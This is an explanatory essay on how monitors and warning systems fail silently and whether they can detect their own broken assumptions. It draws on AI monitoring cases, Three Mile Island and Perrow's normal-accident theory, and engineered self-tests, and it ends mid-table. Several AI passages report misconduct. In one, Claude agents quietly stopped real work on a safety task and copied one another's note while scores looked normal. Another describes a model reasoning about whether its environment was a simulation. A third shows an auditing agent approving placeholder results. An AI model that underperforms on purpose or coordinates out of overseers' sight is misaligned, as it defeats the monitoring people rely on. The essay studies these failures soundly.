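# Can monitors and warning systems detect their own invalid assumptions?

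## What monitors assume and how they fail without notice

A monitor is a device, program or model that watches a system and raises an alarm when it detects signs of a problem. Examples include smoke detectors, banks' fraud filters and the language models that AI companies now use to watch other language models. A monitor gives correct warnings only while certain assumptions hold about the world, its sensors and the data its makers used to set it up. When one of those assumptions fails, the monitor often goes on reporting as before. How well it can detect the failure itself depends largely on which assumption failed.

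*AGON* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) describes a research system of the same name in which language-model agents plan experiments, write and run the code, and audit the results. In one robotics experiment, the system trained a policy, the program that decides a robot's movements. The robot never touched its target object in 1,280 episodes, yet normal completion was reported for every one. The paper gives the case a single sentence, so it isn't clear what "normal completion" recorded. It probably meant that each run went through its steps and ended without a crash, which could be true whether or not the robot touched anything.

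In a silent failure like this one, a monitor has stopped being reliable (or never was) while its outputs still look normal. Sun and colleagues grade failures by how hard they are to notice. A visible failure leaves a crash log or an absurd number. A partially visible one would be found if a fresh AI agent went through the whole workspace. An invisible one requires a human scientist who knows the field. They class the robot case as invisible because noticing it means comparing the results with some expectation, and their agents had none. This case may have been easier to detect than that, since a simple counter of contacts with the object would have read zero, though someone would have had to think of counting contacts.

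### What the operator sees

An evaluator, or judge, is a person, program or model that grades the outputs of another system. Many AI monitors are judges that can also raise an alarm. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of such monitors, has a language model give a yes-or-no verdict on whether misbehaviour is present. In a second version, the model must also quote its evidence. Checking a verdict requires ground truth, the correct answer for each case. A recorded ground-truth answer is called a label, and data without labels are unlabelled. Nearly all the data a monitor processes in daily use are unlabelled, because monitors are used where the correct answers aren't already available.

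Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 cases, of which 200 are truly bad. The share of bad cases, here 2%, is the prevalence. The monitor flags 90% of the bad cases (its hit rate) and 1% of the good ones (its false-alarm rate). The counts come out like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Truly good | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

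This monitor is working properly, even though more than a third of its alarms are false. Good cases outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so flagging even 1% of the good cases produces many false alarms.

The operator sees only the bottom row. Staff who follow up every alarm will also learn that 180 were right and 98 wrong, but they won't learn about the 20 misses, which make up about one in 486 of the passed cases. So ordinary operation never reveals the hit rate, which is probably the number people care about most. The bottom row doesn't determine the rows above it either, because a monitor that began to miss many more bad cases would still raise 278 alarms if its false alarms rose by the same amount.

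### Three questions about one alarm

Saying that a monitor works can mean at least three things: that it is running, that its signal still tracks the thing it stands for, or that the statistics behind its threshold still hold. The threshold is the signal level at which the alarm goes off, and designers usually pick it from past data so that the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both tolerable. Establishing one of these doesn't establish the other two, as an ordinary smoke alarm shows.

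Kidde's *How to Tell If Your Smoke Alarm is Working* warns that a lit power light does not necessarily mean a working alarm, and recommends pressing the test button, which sounds the alarm if the circuitry, horn and battery work. In March 2018, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of about 452,000 Kidde alarms because a yellow cap could stay on after manufacture and cover one of the two smoke sensors (*Kidde Recalls Dual Sensor Smoke Alarms*, 2018). Kidde does not list smoke reaching a sensor among the things the button tests, so an alarm with the cap on could presumably pass. CPSC asked owners to take the alarm down and look for the cap through the opening in its side, rather than press the button. Some alarms test more than Kidde's button does. Google's Nest Protect, for example, checks its smoke sensor every 200 seconds, according to Google's *How Nest Protect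 lets you know it's working*.

An alarm with no cap and two good sensors still has a threshold, and its approval rests on how it responded to test fires. UL's *Enhanced Safety Standards Released* recounts that UL 217, the American standard for smoke alarms, long relied on wood and paper fires. Forty years ago furniture was mostly cotton, wood or silk, and NEMA's *New Tests for Smoke Alarms and Detectors* (2018) describes how polyurethane foam and polyester took over. UL found that foam smoke has different characteristics from the smoke in the existing tests, and two foam fires were added to the standard. A pass on the old tests had become weaker evidence about the fires people were likely to have, though older alarms may still have detected foam fires. Pressing an alarm's test button could not have revealed this, because no part inside the alarm had broken.

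AI monitors fail in the same ways. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was wrong for eleven months about whether one of its monitors was running. It uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports these figures, drawing on a risk report that Anthropic published that August. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. This left an empty record, but a working classifier could have left one almost as empty if the contractors were well behaved. An operator in the 10,000-case example would notice a count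 of zero because they expect about 278, whereas nobody seems to have had an expected count for this traffic. Anthropic conceded that its previous risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

A monitor can also keep running normally while its signal gradually stops reflecting what people use it to measure. A commentary on the same document, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while working on a safety research task. They were to find training data that looks harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned, and an automated pipeline scored their results. One agent grew uneasy about the task and wrote in the notebook that it would stop looking for new techniques and only polish old ones. Other agents read the note and did the same, but the scores kept moving normally. After three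 days, a person noticed that progress seemed slow, opened the notebook and found the explanation written there. The scores measured the datasets, but the researchers had been using them to judge whether the agents were doing the task.

The link can also break because the monitored system has changed. OpenAI says that many safety controls judge one action at a time, which is no longer enough to track the intent of a whole run when models work alone for hours or days. A monitor may judge every action correctly and still miss that intent.

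In AI monitoring, the counterpart of foam furniture is a new model or a new group of users whose outputs differ from those the developers used to choose the threshold. The monitor still runs and its score still means roughly what it did before, but the 90% and 1% statistics are no longer accurate.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, reach a similar division from the software side. In their own memory system for AI agents, they found ten mechanisms that were correctly built and connected to live code but were inert or unobservable at the last step. They conclude that "implemented, reachable and effective are three different questions". One of the ten was a learner meant to find out which ways of searching the memory give useful results. For each option it keeps a running total of successes, α, and of failures, β, and estimates the success rate as α/(α+β). Because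 of a mismatch in identifiers, no real feedback ever arrived, and the software recorded a neutral result instead, half a success and half a failure. After n uses, both totals had therefore grown by exactly n/2. If the totals start out equal, the estimate stays at one half as long as only neutral results arrive, and each one makes the estimate harder for later evidence to shift. They found this pattern in all 459 options they examined, after 5,657 uses, and the use counter had gone up the whole time. Their account of their own product needs less caution than usual because they are retracting claims they had made for it.

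### Who watches the monitor

The natural remedy is to add a second monitor that checks the first. In the running example, a second model could reread the 9,722 passed cases and look for the 20 misses. If it has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate as the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it will find 18 of the 20 and also flag 97 good cases. Even in this favourable case, a person or a third monitor must then sort the 115 flags. If the two models have the same blind spot, the second may find none of the 20, and its failure to flag them will look like confirmation that they were passed correctly. Like the first monitor, the second works only if it is running, its signal tracks the right thing and its threshold suits the data.

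*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) asks "who or what monitors the judges?" and says that infinite monitoring chains are inevitable whenever we lack the ground truth and do not want to simply trust the experts. Two related papers offer more hope. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) points out that each task in the chain is simpler than the last. For example, picking the better of two essays is easier than writing one, and checking the pick is easier still. This helps, though people and models get simple questions wrong too. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) makes the stronger claim that a complete logic of how judges can agree and disagree "terminates evaluation chains".

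A check based on arithmetic needs no monitor of its own, because arithmetic has no sensor that can be covered and no threshold that can go out of date. If two judges disagree about which tasks a third system got right, at least one of them has made a mistake, and we can know this without an answer key. But when the judges agree, as Corrada-Emmanuel stresses, the check cannot establish that they are correct, because they may all have made the same mistake. Such checks therefore end the chain of monitors needing monitors only for failures that produce disagreement.

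The AGON project ran into a messier version of the regress. According to an appendix, the researchers asked for videos of the simulated robot to check whether their trained policies really worked. The videos showed objects floating and grippers closing on empty air, and the researchers spent a day convinced that the experiment had collapsed. It reports that the policy was fine and that the video renderer had frozen and produced corrupted frames. This account needs some caution because the AGON system itself wrote the appendix, as a showcase. The main text, which Sun and colleagues present as their own, says that videos with the same symptoms were real evidence of a bad policy and that the agents had ignored it. These may be two incidents or two accounts of one. Either way, a researcher with a good-looking number and a bad-looking video has two monitors that disagree and no rule for choosing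 between them.

### Detecting a failure and being caught in one

A workable standard for whether a monitor detects its own failure has two parts. The failure must leave evidence in the monitor's inputs, outputs or stored records, and the monitor must raise an alarm based on that evidence without being given the right answers. The clearest case is a self-alarm, an output that by itself shows that one of the monitor's assumptions is false. For example, if a program estimates a probability as −0.1, at least one of its assumptions must be wrong because probabilities can't be negative, though the number may not show which.

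The repair that Bhardwaj and colleagues made to their memory system comes close to this standard. They added a check that reads the learner's stored totals and reports a stall if the estimate has not moved from its starting value after a set number of observations. The check itself assumes that real feedback would have moved the estimate by then. Their general rule that "a signal derived from the mechanism it evaluates cannot detect that mechanism's failure" seems too strong as stated, because the stored totals came from the learner and still revealed its failure. The count of uses also came from the learner, but it was useless as a check because it would have risen whether or not anything was being learned.

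An outside check can test a monitor with information the monitor lacks. Security Sales & Integration's *Putting Smoke Detectors to the Test* describes how a technician can release a measured substance into a smoke detector to find out how much it takes to set it off. After Anthropic found the classifiers that had not been working, it ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people had typed during the affected period. The Next Web reports that Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is only partly reassuring, because Sonnet 5 could also miss misuse, and The Next Web does not mention anyone reading the transcripts it passed, where any misses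 would be.

Sometimes a system contains the information needed to detect a failure, but only an outsider uses it. The AGON appendix also describes such a case. An auditing agent approved a finished experiment after checking that the folders existed and the number of files was right, but more than thirty of the files held placeholders instead of results. The researchers later gave the same folder to a single fresh model and told it only that it was taking over the project and should decide the next step. It opened the files and saw the problem at once. The auditor could have detected the failure by the standard above.

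What prompts a check matters more than who carries it out. A letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, discusses a series of incidents involving the company's models. In one, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The earliest incident dated from April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic's staff began reviewing their evaluation transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The letter is adversarial, and the dates alone do not prove that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. If it did, the detection was external, even though Anthropic's staff reviewed the company's own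 records.

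## Perrow on why warnings fail in complex systems

In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have accidents that no warning can prevent. His example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated in 1999) extended the argument to chemical plants, aircraft, ships and early-warning systems.

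Perrow's argument rests on two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the extent to which the parts of a system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that trouble spreads fast, because steps can't wait, their order is fixed and there is little slack to absorb a mistake. Perrow uses the two ideas almost interchangeably in the 1981 article but separates them in the book. In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, he gives examples of systems that have one property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, since nobody can isolate a failing section from the rest, but it is simple, since everyone understands what it will do. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

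Perrow classifies nuclear plants as both complex and tightly coupled. Sooner or later, a few small failures will interact in a way that defeats the safeguards, and the failure will spread before anyone understands it. Perrow calls this a normal accident, or system accident. It is "normal" because it follows from the way the system is built, though such accidents may still be rare.

### What the instruments measured

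At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Without that water, the generators could not carry enough heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's cooling water grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened as designed to let steam out, and the reactor shut down. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes, and the reactor lost more than a third of its cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the water, but the operators cut them back because they believed the system was too full, and more than half of the core melted.

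The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel indicated that it had, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close. The light was working and its signal was accurate. It became misleading when the valve stopped responding to commands, and the light did not change when that happened.

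According to Perrow, the same kind of valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants and once before in this reactor. After that earlier failure, the plant installed the light so that operators could tell whether the valve was open. But the light was reliable only if the valve responded correctly to commands, which the plant already knew it sometimes failed to do. A sensor on the valve itself would have been better, though presumably more expensive. The book compares the light to a fault in the American missile-warning system, whose staff knew what they had commanded their equipment to send but couldn't see what it sent.

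A second false assumption did more damage. No instrument directly measured the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor that normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. This inference works only while the rest of the system is full of liquid water. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer, so the gauge rose while the core was losing water.

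The gauge was again correct about what it measured, the water level in the pressurizer. The plant had trained its operators not to let the pressurizer fill completely, or "go solid", because they would then have trouble controlling the pressure. When the level rose, they cut back the emergency pumps. Perrow reports that even after the accident, an official at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, was reluctant to encourage a direct gauge for the core, saying it would increase other problems.

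### Three kinds of warning

In his article, Perrow sorts warnings into three kinds, and Three Mile Island had all of them: small deviations that set off no significant alarm, alarms that people explain away, and past accidents.

The drain pipe below the relief valve is an example of a deviation. Steam escaping through the valve heated the pipe, so operators could check the light against the pipe's temperature. One emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open, and another called for closing a backup valve at 130°F. But the relief valve or one near it had been leaking for weeks, and the pipe was often at about 198°F in ordinary operation, which made the 200°F threshold useless. On the morning of the accident, the shift supervisor took the reading to be about 230°F and attributed it to heat left from when the valve had opened properly a little earlier. The recorded temperature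 reached 285°F. Perrow thinks the operators probably misread the display because the higher figure didn't fit what they believed was happening.

There were many other deviations. A pump had come on by itself about a month earlier, and an air line had sprung a sizable leak two weeks before the accident. None of this was unusual for heavy industry. Perrow uses ammonia plants for comparison, which averaged ten or eleven shutdowns a year and a fire every eleven months. Anyone who treated each such event as the start of a disaster would have been wrong nearly every time.

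Alarms are supposed to show operators which deviations are important. In the first few minutes of the accident at Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off, and the Commission found that the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Perrow adds that the operators had to turn alarms off, and that the computer printing the plant's data fell as much as an hour and a half behind. One operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Each alarm may have been correct, but together they did little to help the operators decide what to do next.

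Operators could dismiss even an isolated alarm. That afternoon, hydrogen burned inside the containment building and caused a sharp pressure spike, which automatically started a safeguard system. An operator testified that "we kind of wrote it off at the time as possibly instrument malfunction". Perrow considers this reasonable, since instruments *were* malfunctioning. An accident makes the ordinary problem of false alarms harder because it makes true alarms likely but also damages sensors and creates strange readings, which makes false alarms more likely too.

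Past accidents should have been the clearest warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency pumps. The plant was running at about 9% of capacity, and they found the valve before the core was damaged. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo urging the company to send its customers clear instructions. According to the Commission, the memo came 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident and led to no new instructions. It reached a manager in customer services, and after months without an answer another engineer asked him about it at the water cooler. The manager said something to the effect that it was fine. The engineer couldn't tell whether he meant that the pressurizer wouldn't fill up or that the core wouldn't be uncovered, and did not pursue it.

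Another engineer, at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had worked out how the pressurizer level could rise while the core lost pressure, and how operators might respond by cutting the pumps. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received his report in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978. The company replied nine months later that it had already considered these matters.

### Why the warnings are clear only afterwards

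Perrow argues that the warnings in this history look obvious because investigators start from the accident and work backwards, picking out the few readings and memos that turned out to matter. The people at the time had all the others as well. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and the regulator had no reasonable system for analysing them. Perrow agrees with the manager in customer services, who insisted when he testified that there had been no failure of communication and that the memo had simply been a low priority.

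To know how well a leaking valve or a memo raising concerns predicts an accident, someone would have to count the plants that had the same leak or memo and no accident. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow complains that nobody investigates those plants. The article also describes a chemical plant in West Virginia that federal inspectors declared very safe shortly before it had an accident. Afterwards they returned, called it an accident waiting to happen, and fined the owner. The plant may have been dangerous all along, but the inspectors knew the outcome when they made their second judgement.

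Even in hindsight, the right response isn't always clear. After Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox told operators to keep the emergency pumps running. Perrow reports that these instructions proved dangerous at another plant several months later, and that the company revised them to be closer to the old ones.

Perrow writes that the warning of an incomprehensible and unimaginable event "cannot be seen, because it cannot ...". He means that people need some idea of what might be happening before they can recognize a reading as a sign of it. Otherwise, they explain the reading with something they already know. A supervisor at the plant described doing this: "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about."

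This seems right as a description of the control room that morning, but too strong as a description of the accident. The engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had imagined the central mechanism in some detail, and the people at Babcock & Wilcox who wrote about Davis-Besse had seen much of it happen. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, reviewed eight investigations in *Three Mile Island* (1980) and noted that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but hadn't considered most of them important. So people had imagined the accident but couldn't get it treated as urgent, which is probably an easier failure to fix than not imagining it at all.

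### Faster warnings and their cost

Perrow doubts that it would help to connect the parts of the industry more closely, so that a near miss in Ohio reaches Pennsylvania within days. If some seventy plants, the manufacturers, the laboratories and the regulator all passed every irregularity to one another, they would have more signals than they could handle. Loose connections let each organisation absorb small shocks and pass on a summary, but that summary can leave out the one report that mattered. He therefore sees a dilemma in which tight coupling encourages normal accidents, "but loose coupling muffles warnings".

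The dilemma is less strict than it sounds, because the tight coupling that spreads failures is between the pumps and pipes of a single plant, while the loose coupling that hinders warnings is between organisations. An industry could in principle build plants with more slack in their machinery and also share information about them more quickly.

Perrow's book describes a similar case in aviation. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a confusing map and the instructions from air traffic control. United Airlines had already warned its own pilots about the hazard through an internal reporting programme, but TWA had no such programme. The following year the United States set up a national system that gives people who report incidents immunity in all but extreme cases. It received more than 4,000 reports a year, twice as many as the nuclear regulator was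 struggling with, and Perrow thought nuclear power and shipping would benefit greatly from something similar. The volume of reports therefore can't be the whole problem. Much depends on whether somebody has the time and independence to read them, and that person still has to decide which ones matter, as the manager at Babcock & Wilcox was supposed to do.

### Safety devices that cause failures

Engineers usually guard against a part failing by adding a duplicate, such as a second sensor. This approach is vulnerable to common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several parts at once.

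Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor fails on 1% of the occasions when someone needs it. Two sensors that fail independently will both be out on one occasion in 10,000. But if a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as a common power supply, that cause alone will disable both on one occasion in 1,000, about ten times as often. Adding a third sensor on the same supply would cut the risk of all three failing independently to one in a million, but the shared supply would still disable them all on one occasion in 1,000.

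*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a real case like this, in which an airliner lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the seals off all three oil plugs. The engines were separate but shared the same maintenance.

The calculation shows only that extra parts may help less than expected. Perrow's book goes further and argues that they can also create new failures, citing E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*. Hagen's review, *Common-mode/common cause failure*, attributes potential failures of this kind to added complexity in system designs and calls them "the product of a supersafe philosophy". Each new device needs power, wiring, maintenance and testing, and any of these can spread one fault to several parts. Hagen also complained that every proposed fix added more of the same complexity.

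Safety devices sometimes cause the failure. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow also describes a Ranger space probe that reached the moon with its power supplies drained because of a short circuit in a testing circuit, which had been included as a safety device. The Ranger case shows that having a system test itself can introduce new ways for it to fail.

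Extra protection can also change what people are willing to risk. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) say that the managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather relied partly on a backup seal to hold if the main one failed. The main seal's failure led the backup to fail too. The valve light at Three Mile Island may have had a similar effect. Operators with no light might have suspected the valve sooner, though one accident isn't enough to show that.

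None of this establishes that redundancy does more harm than good. When a backup works, there is no accident to write about, so a collection of accidents will contain mostly backups that failed. Perrow grants part of this when he says that most things that go wrong don't matter because "the redundancies are plentiful".

### The reply from high-reliability research

The political scientist Todd La Porte and the organisational researcher Karlene Roberts studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work but seldom have disasters. Their examples included air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. Leveson and colleagues summarise the school as saying that such organisations give safety a high priority, know their technology thoroughly, pay close attention to small problems and try to learn from them. They also duplicate people as well as parts. On a carrier,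 for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft. If this account is right, an organisation can train itself to notice the deviations that Perrow expects it to explain away.

Leveson and colleagues think the examples of air traffic control and aircraft carriers don't refute Perrow, because both systems are loosely coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. Dulac and colleagues even say that the good record of these relatively simple, loosely coupled systems seems to support Perrow. They add that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other risky activities.

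Aircraft carriers suggest that people's response to a warning depends partly on what they lose if it is false, a point Perrow underplays. Even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing, and the crew can act on weak evidence because aborting is nearly always safe and has little downside in peacetime. A nuclear plant loses money whenever it shuts down, and Perrow describes the reasoning that results: "If we shut down for every little thing..." People may be ignoring warnings because heeding a false one is expensive, even if they understand what a true one would mean.

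According to Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009), in *Reconciliation can lead to better application*, Perrow held that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices. In *Accidents, Normal* he relies on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who compared normal accident theory and high-reliability theory with accidents and near misses in the American nuclear arsenal and found the high-reliability account inadequate. Leveson and colleagues respond that Sagan's cases could equally show how well defended the arsenal was, since none of the near misses ended in a detonation.

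### Is Perrow too pessimistic about design?

Leveson, an engineer, accepts that complexity and tight coupling raise risk, but disputes Perrow's conclusion that they make accidents inevitable. She and her colleagues argue that Perrow treats redundancy as the only way to make a system safer, when it is among the least effective. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or fit interlocks that physically prevent a hazardous action. Many of these measures make a system simpler. Designers can also limit the harm from accidents they did not foresee. Dulac and colleagues point out that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing all the ways it might sink.

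Three Mile Island gives this criticism some support. Babcock & Wilcox later arranged for the reactor to shut down whenever the turbine did, which made the plant less dependent on the relief valve. This reduced the hazard without requiring operators to notice anything.

Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow looks for accidents in which something breaks. They describe the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during descent. The software's engineers had been led to expect that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut off the engines too early. The legs, the software and the engines all performed as specified. A second copy of the same software would presumably have done the same thing, so redundancy would not have helped. The false assumption was about what the signal meant, much as it was with the pressurizer gauge.

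Perrow's side can answer some of this criticism, because he never said that all risky systems were beyond repair. *Accidents, Normal* recommends redesigning some of them to be simpler and more loosely coupled, and observes that most industries have moved that way over time. It also says that the efficient American reactors are less forgiving than some slower designs. Leveson and colleagues agree that simple, loose designs are often less efficient, so a good part of the disagreement is about whether owners will accept less efficient systems. After the Fukushima disaster, Perrow (2011) still wrote that some systems "are just too dangerous to exist, because they cannot be made safe".

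Perrow has a weaker answer to the charge that his theory predicts the wrong things. Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in his most dangerous category, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and commercial flying is very safe. Mining ranks low but kills many people. Perrow can reply that he was predicting system accidents, not the total number of accidents. He says that Chernobyl, Bhopal, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in each. But this leaves the theory with few cases, as Bourrier (2011) observes, and makes it hard to test. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that even a long record without a system accident does not rule out one in the future. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he may have judged how complex and coupled some systems were partly from how often they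 had accidents.

Even Perrow's main example, Three Mile Island, is open to dispute. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) offers an alternative to his technological explanation. The plant had taken three auxiliary pumps out of service two weeks before the accident, in violation of federal rules. Its own procedure also called for closing the backup valve when a drain pipe reached 130°F, but the plant was running with the pipe far hotter than that. Following the procedure might have prevented the accident. These look like ordinary management failures that could have been avoided.

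### Evidence the plant already had

Perrow's evidence shows that people and organisations sort warnings by priority, explain strange readings with familiar causes, and distrust instruments that have been wrong before. It also shows that these responses can be sensible at the time and still turn out to be disastrous. This doesn't prove that a monitor can't detect its own false assumptions. To do so, a monitor needs evidence of the failure and an alarm based on that evidence, and the plant at Three Mile Island already had much of the evidence.

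The control room displayed both the pressure and the temperature of the cooling water, but the Commission noted that nothing directly indicated that the two together meant the water was turning to steam. Because the boiling point of water at a given pressure is known, a simple calculation from the two readings could have raised an alarm. That alarm would have meant that the pressurizer gauge was no longer a reliable guide to how much water was in the core. It would have depended on the pressure and temperature sensors working, and on a designer having anticipated boiling.

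A simpler check would have needed even less foresight. The pressurizer's level and pressure normally behaved consistently with each other. The plant's superintendent of technical support, who arrived about 45 minutes into the accident, had never seen the level so high while the pressure was low. A program that had only records of normal operation could have flagged the combination as new without identifying the cause.

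An alarm might not have changed anything, and here Perrow's argument is strong. The operators could already see both readings and knew that they were strange. An alarm would have repeated what they knew, along with a hundred other alarms. The leak stopped at 6:22, when someone finally closed the backup valve. Perrow credits the insight of someone who had just arrived. One of the operators on duty gave that explanation too, but he also testified that they closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do.

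## How engineered alarm systems test themselves

A broken alarm usually looks the same as an alarm with nothing to detect. Engineers can tell the two apart in several ways. They can design the alarm so that its normal, quiet state requires continuous activity, which stops when a part breaks. They can also feed it a signal whose correct result they know, or compare several measurements that ought to agree. These methods all work well against the faults their designers anticipated.

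### Signals that stop when something breaks

A heartbeat is a short message that a device sends at fixed intervals, perhaps every ten seconds, to show that it is running. The receiver starts a timer after each message and raises an alarm if the next one doesn't arrive in time. A dead battery, a crashed program and a cut cable all stop the messages, so one timer can detect all three. The method assumes that the part sending the heartbeat will stop when the useful part of the device stops. This is often false in software, because a small routine can keep sending messages after the routine that looks for problems has frozen.

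A watchdog timer does a similar job inside one machine. It is a countdown timer, usually in separate hardware. The program must reset it before it reaches zero, or the watchdog restarts the processor or puts the equipment into a safe state. Suppose a program runs its main loop 20 times a second and resets a one-second watchdog each time. If the loop hangs, the watchdog restarts the processor within a second. But if a bug makes the program skip half its checks and still reach the reset instruction, the watchdog does nothing. Some watchdogs reject resets that come too early, which catches a loop that runs too fast. Designers can also allow a reset only after every important task has reported finishing. This catches a task that hangs, but not one that finishes with the wrong answer.

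Factories often wire their instruments so that a cut wire can be detected. For example, a sensor might work out the level of water in a 10-metre tank from the pressure at the bottom and send the result as an electric current. If an empty tank gave zero current, a cut wire would look like an empty tank. Many industrial instruments therefore use a range of 4 to 20 milliamperes (mA). An empty tank gives 4 mA, a full one gives 20 mA, and each metre of water adds 1.6 mA. A current of zero then indicates a fault, since no water level could produce it. Instruments that detect their own faults can report them by sending a current slightly outside the normal range. A sensor stuck at 12 mA is harder to catch, because 12 mA is also the normal reading for 5 metres of water.

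### Tests with a known answer

Finding a stuck sensor requires changing its input and checking whether the output follows. In an end-to-end test of the tank's overflow alarm, a technician might apply the pressure of 9.5 metres of water to the sensor and check that the horn sounds and the pump stops. This tests the sensor, wiring, threshold and horn together. Separate tests of each part could all pass even if somebody had connected the horn to the wrong terminal. Planted test cases for AI and human screeners work on the same principle.

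Engineers call a periodic test for hidden failures a proof test. To estimate how much protection it gives, they can assume that hidden failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, that no automatic diagnostic catches them, and that a test every T hours finds and repairs them all. The probability that the alarm has failed by t hours after a test is then 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when λt is small. This probability rises from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next. Its average, about λT/2, is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the alarm will be out of order when an emergency comes.

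With one hidden failure per million hours and a yearly test, the alarm's average probability of failing in an emergency is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0044, which is roughly one emergency in 228. Monthly tests would improve this to about one in 2,700, but if a technician has to disconnect the alarm for each test, there are twelve chances a year to forget to reconnect it. Automatic diagnostics help by reducing λ, the rate of hidden failures. If the alarm has ten dangerous failures per million hours and its diagnostics catch nine of them, only one stays hidden until the next test.

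The formula depends heavily on the assumption that the test finds every hidden failure. Suppose the yearly test misses a tenth of them, and these remain until the plant replaces the alarm after 20 years. They contribute 0.0000001 × 175,200 / 2, or about 0.0088, while the failures that the test does find contribute about 0.0039. The total is nearly three times the original figure, and most of it comes from the tenth that the test misses. Failures that nobody has thought of don't appear in the calculation.

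### Circuits that check themselves

Some computer circuits test themselves during normal operation. Woodard (1977), in *Design of Digital Systems Using Self-Checking Alternating Logic*, traces the first formal research on them to Carter and Schneider in 1968 and credits Anderson and Metze with developing the theory in 1971. Anderson and Metze (1973), in *Design of Totally Self-Checking Check Circuits for m-Out-of-n Codes*, described checkers that signal an error if their input is invalid or they are faulty themselves. They concluded that such a checker needs no "periodic exercise" to show that it can still detect errors.

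These circuits use codes in which only some combinations of 0s and 1s are valid. A two-rail code, for example, carries each bit on a pair of wires that should always have opposite values. The pairs 01 and 10 are valid, while 00 and 11 mean that something has gone wrong. Smith and Metze (1975), in *General Design Rules*, a report on building self-checking checkers, give the definitions that the field still uses:

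- A circuit is self-testing if every fault on a stated list produces an invalid output for at least one valid input.
- It is fault-secure if no fault on the list ever produces a valid but incorrect output for a valid input.
- It is totally self-checking if it is both.

A fault on the list can't produce a wrong answer that looks valid, and the right input will expose it. A fault-free checker must also give an invalid output whenever its input is invalid.

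A checker needs at least two output wires. If it had only one, with 0 for "valid" and 1 for "error", the wire could stick at 0 and the checker would report that everything was valid from then on. The basic two-rail checker takes two pairs of wires, which we can call a, a′ and b, b′, and combines them into one output pair, f and g:

f = (a AND b) OR (a′ AND b′)

g = (a AND b′) OR (a′ AND b)

There are four valid inputs, and each gives a valid output:

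| a a′ | b b′ | f g |
|---|---|---|
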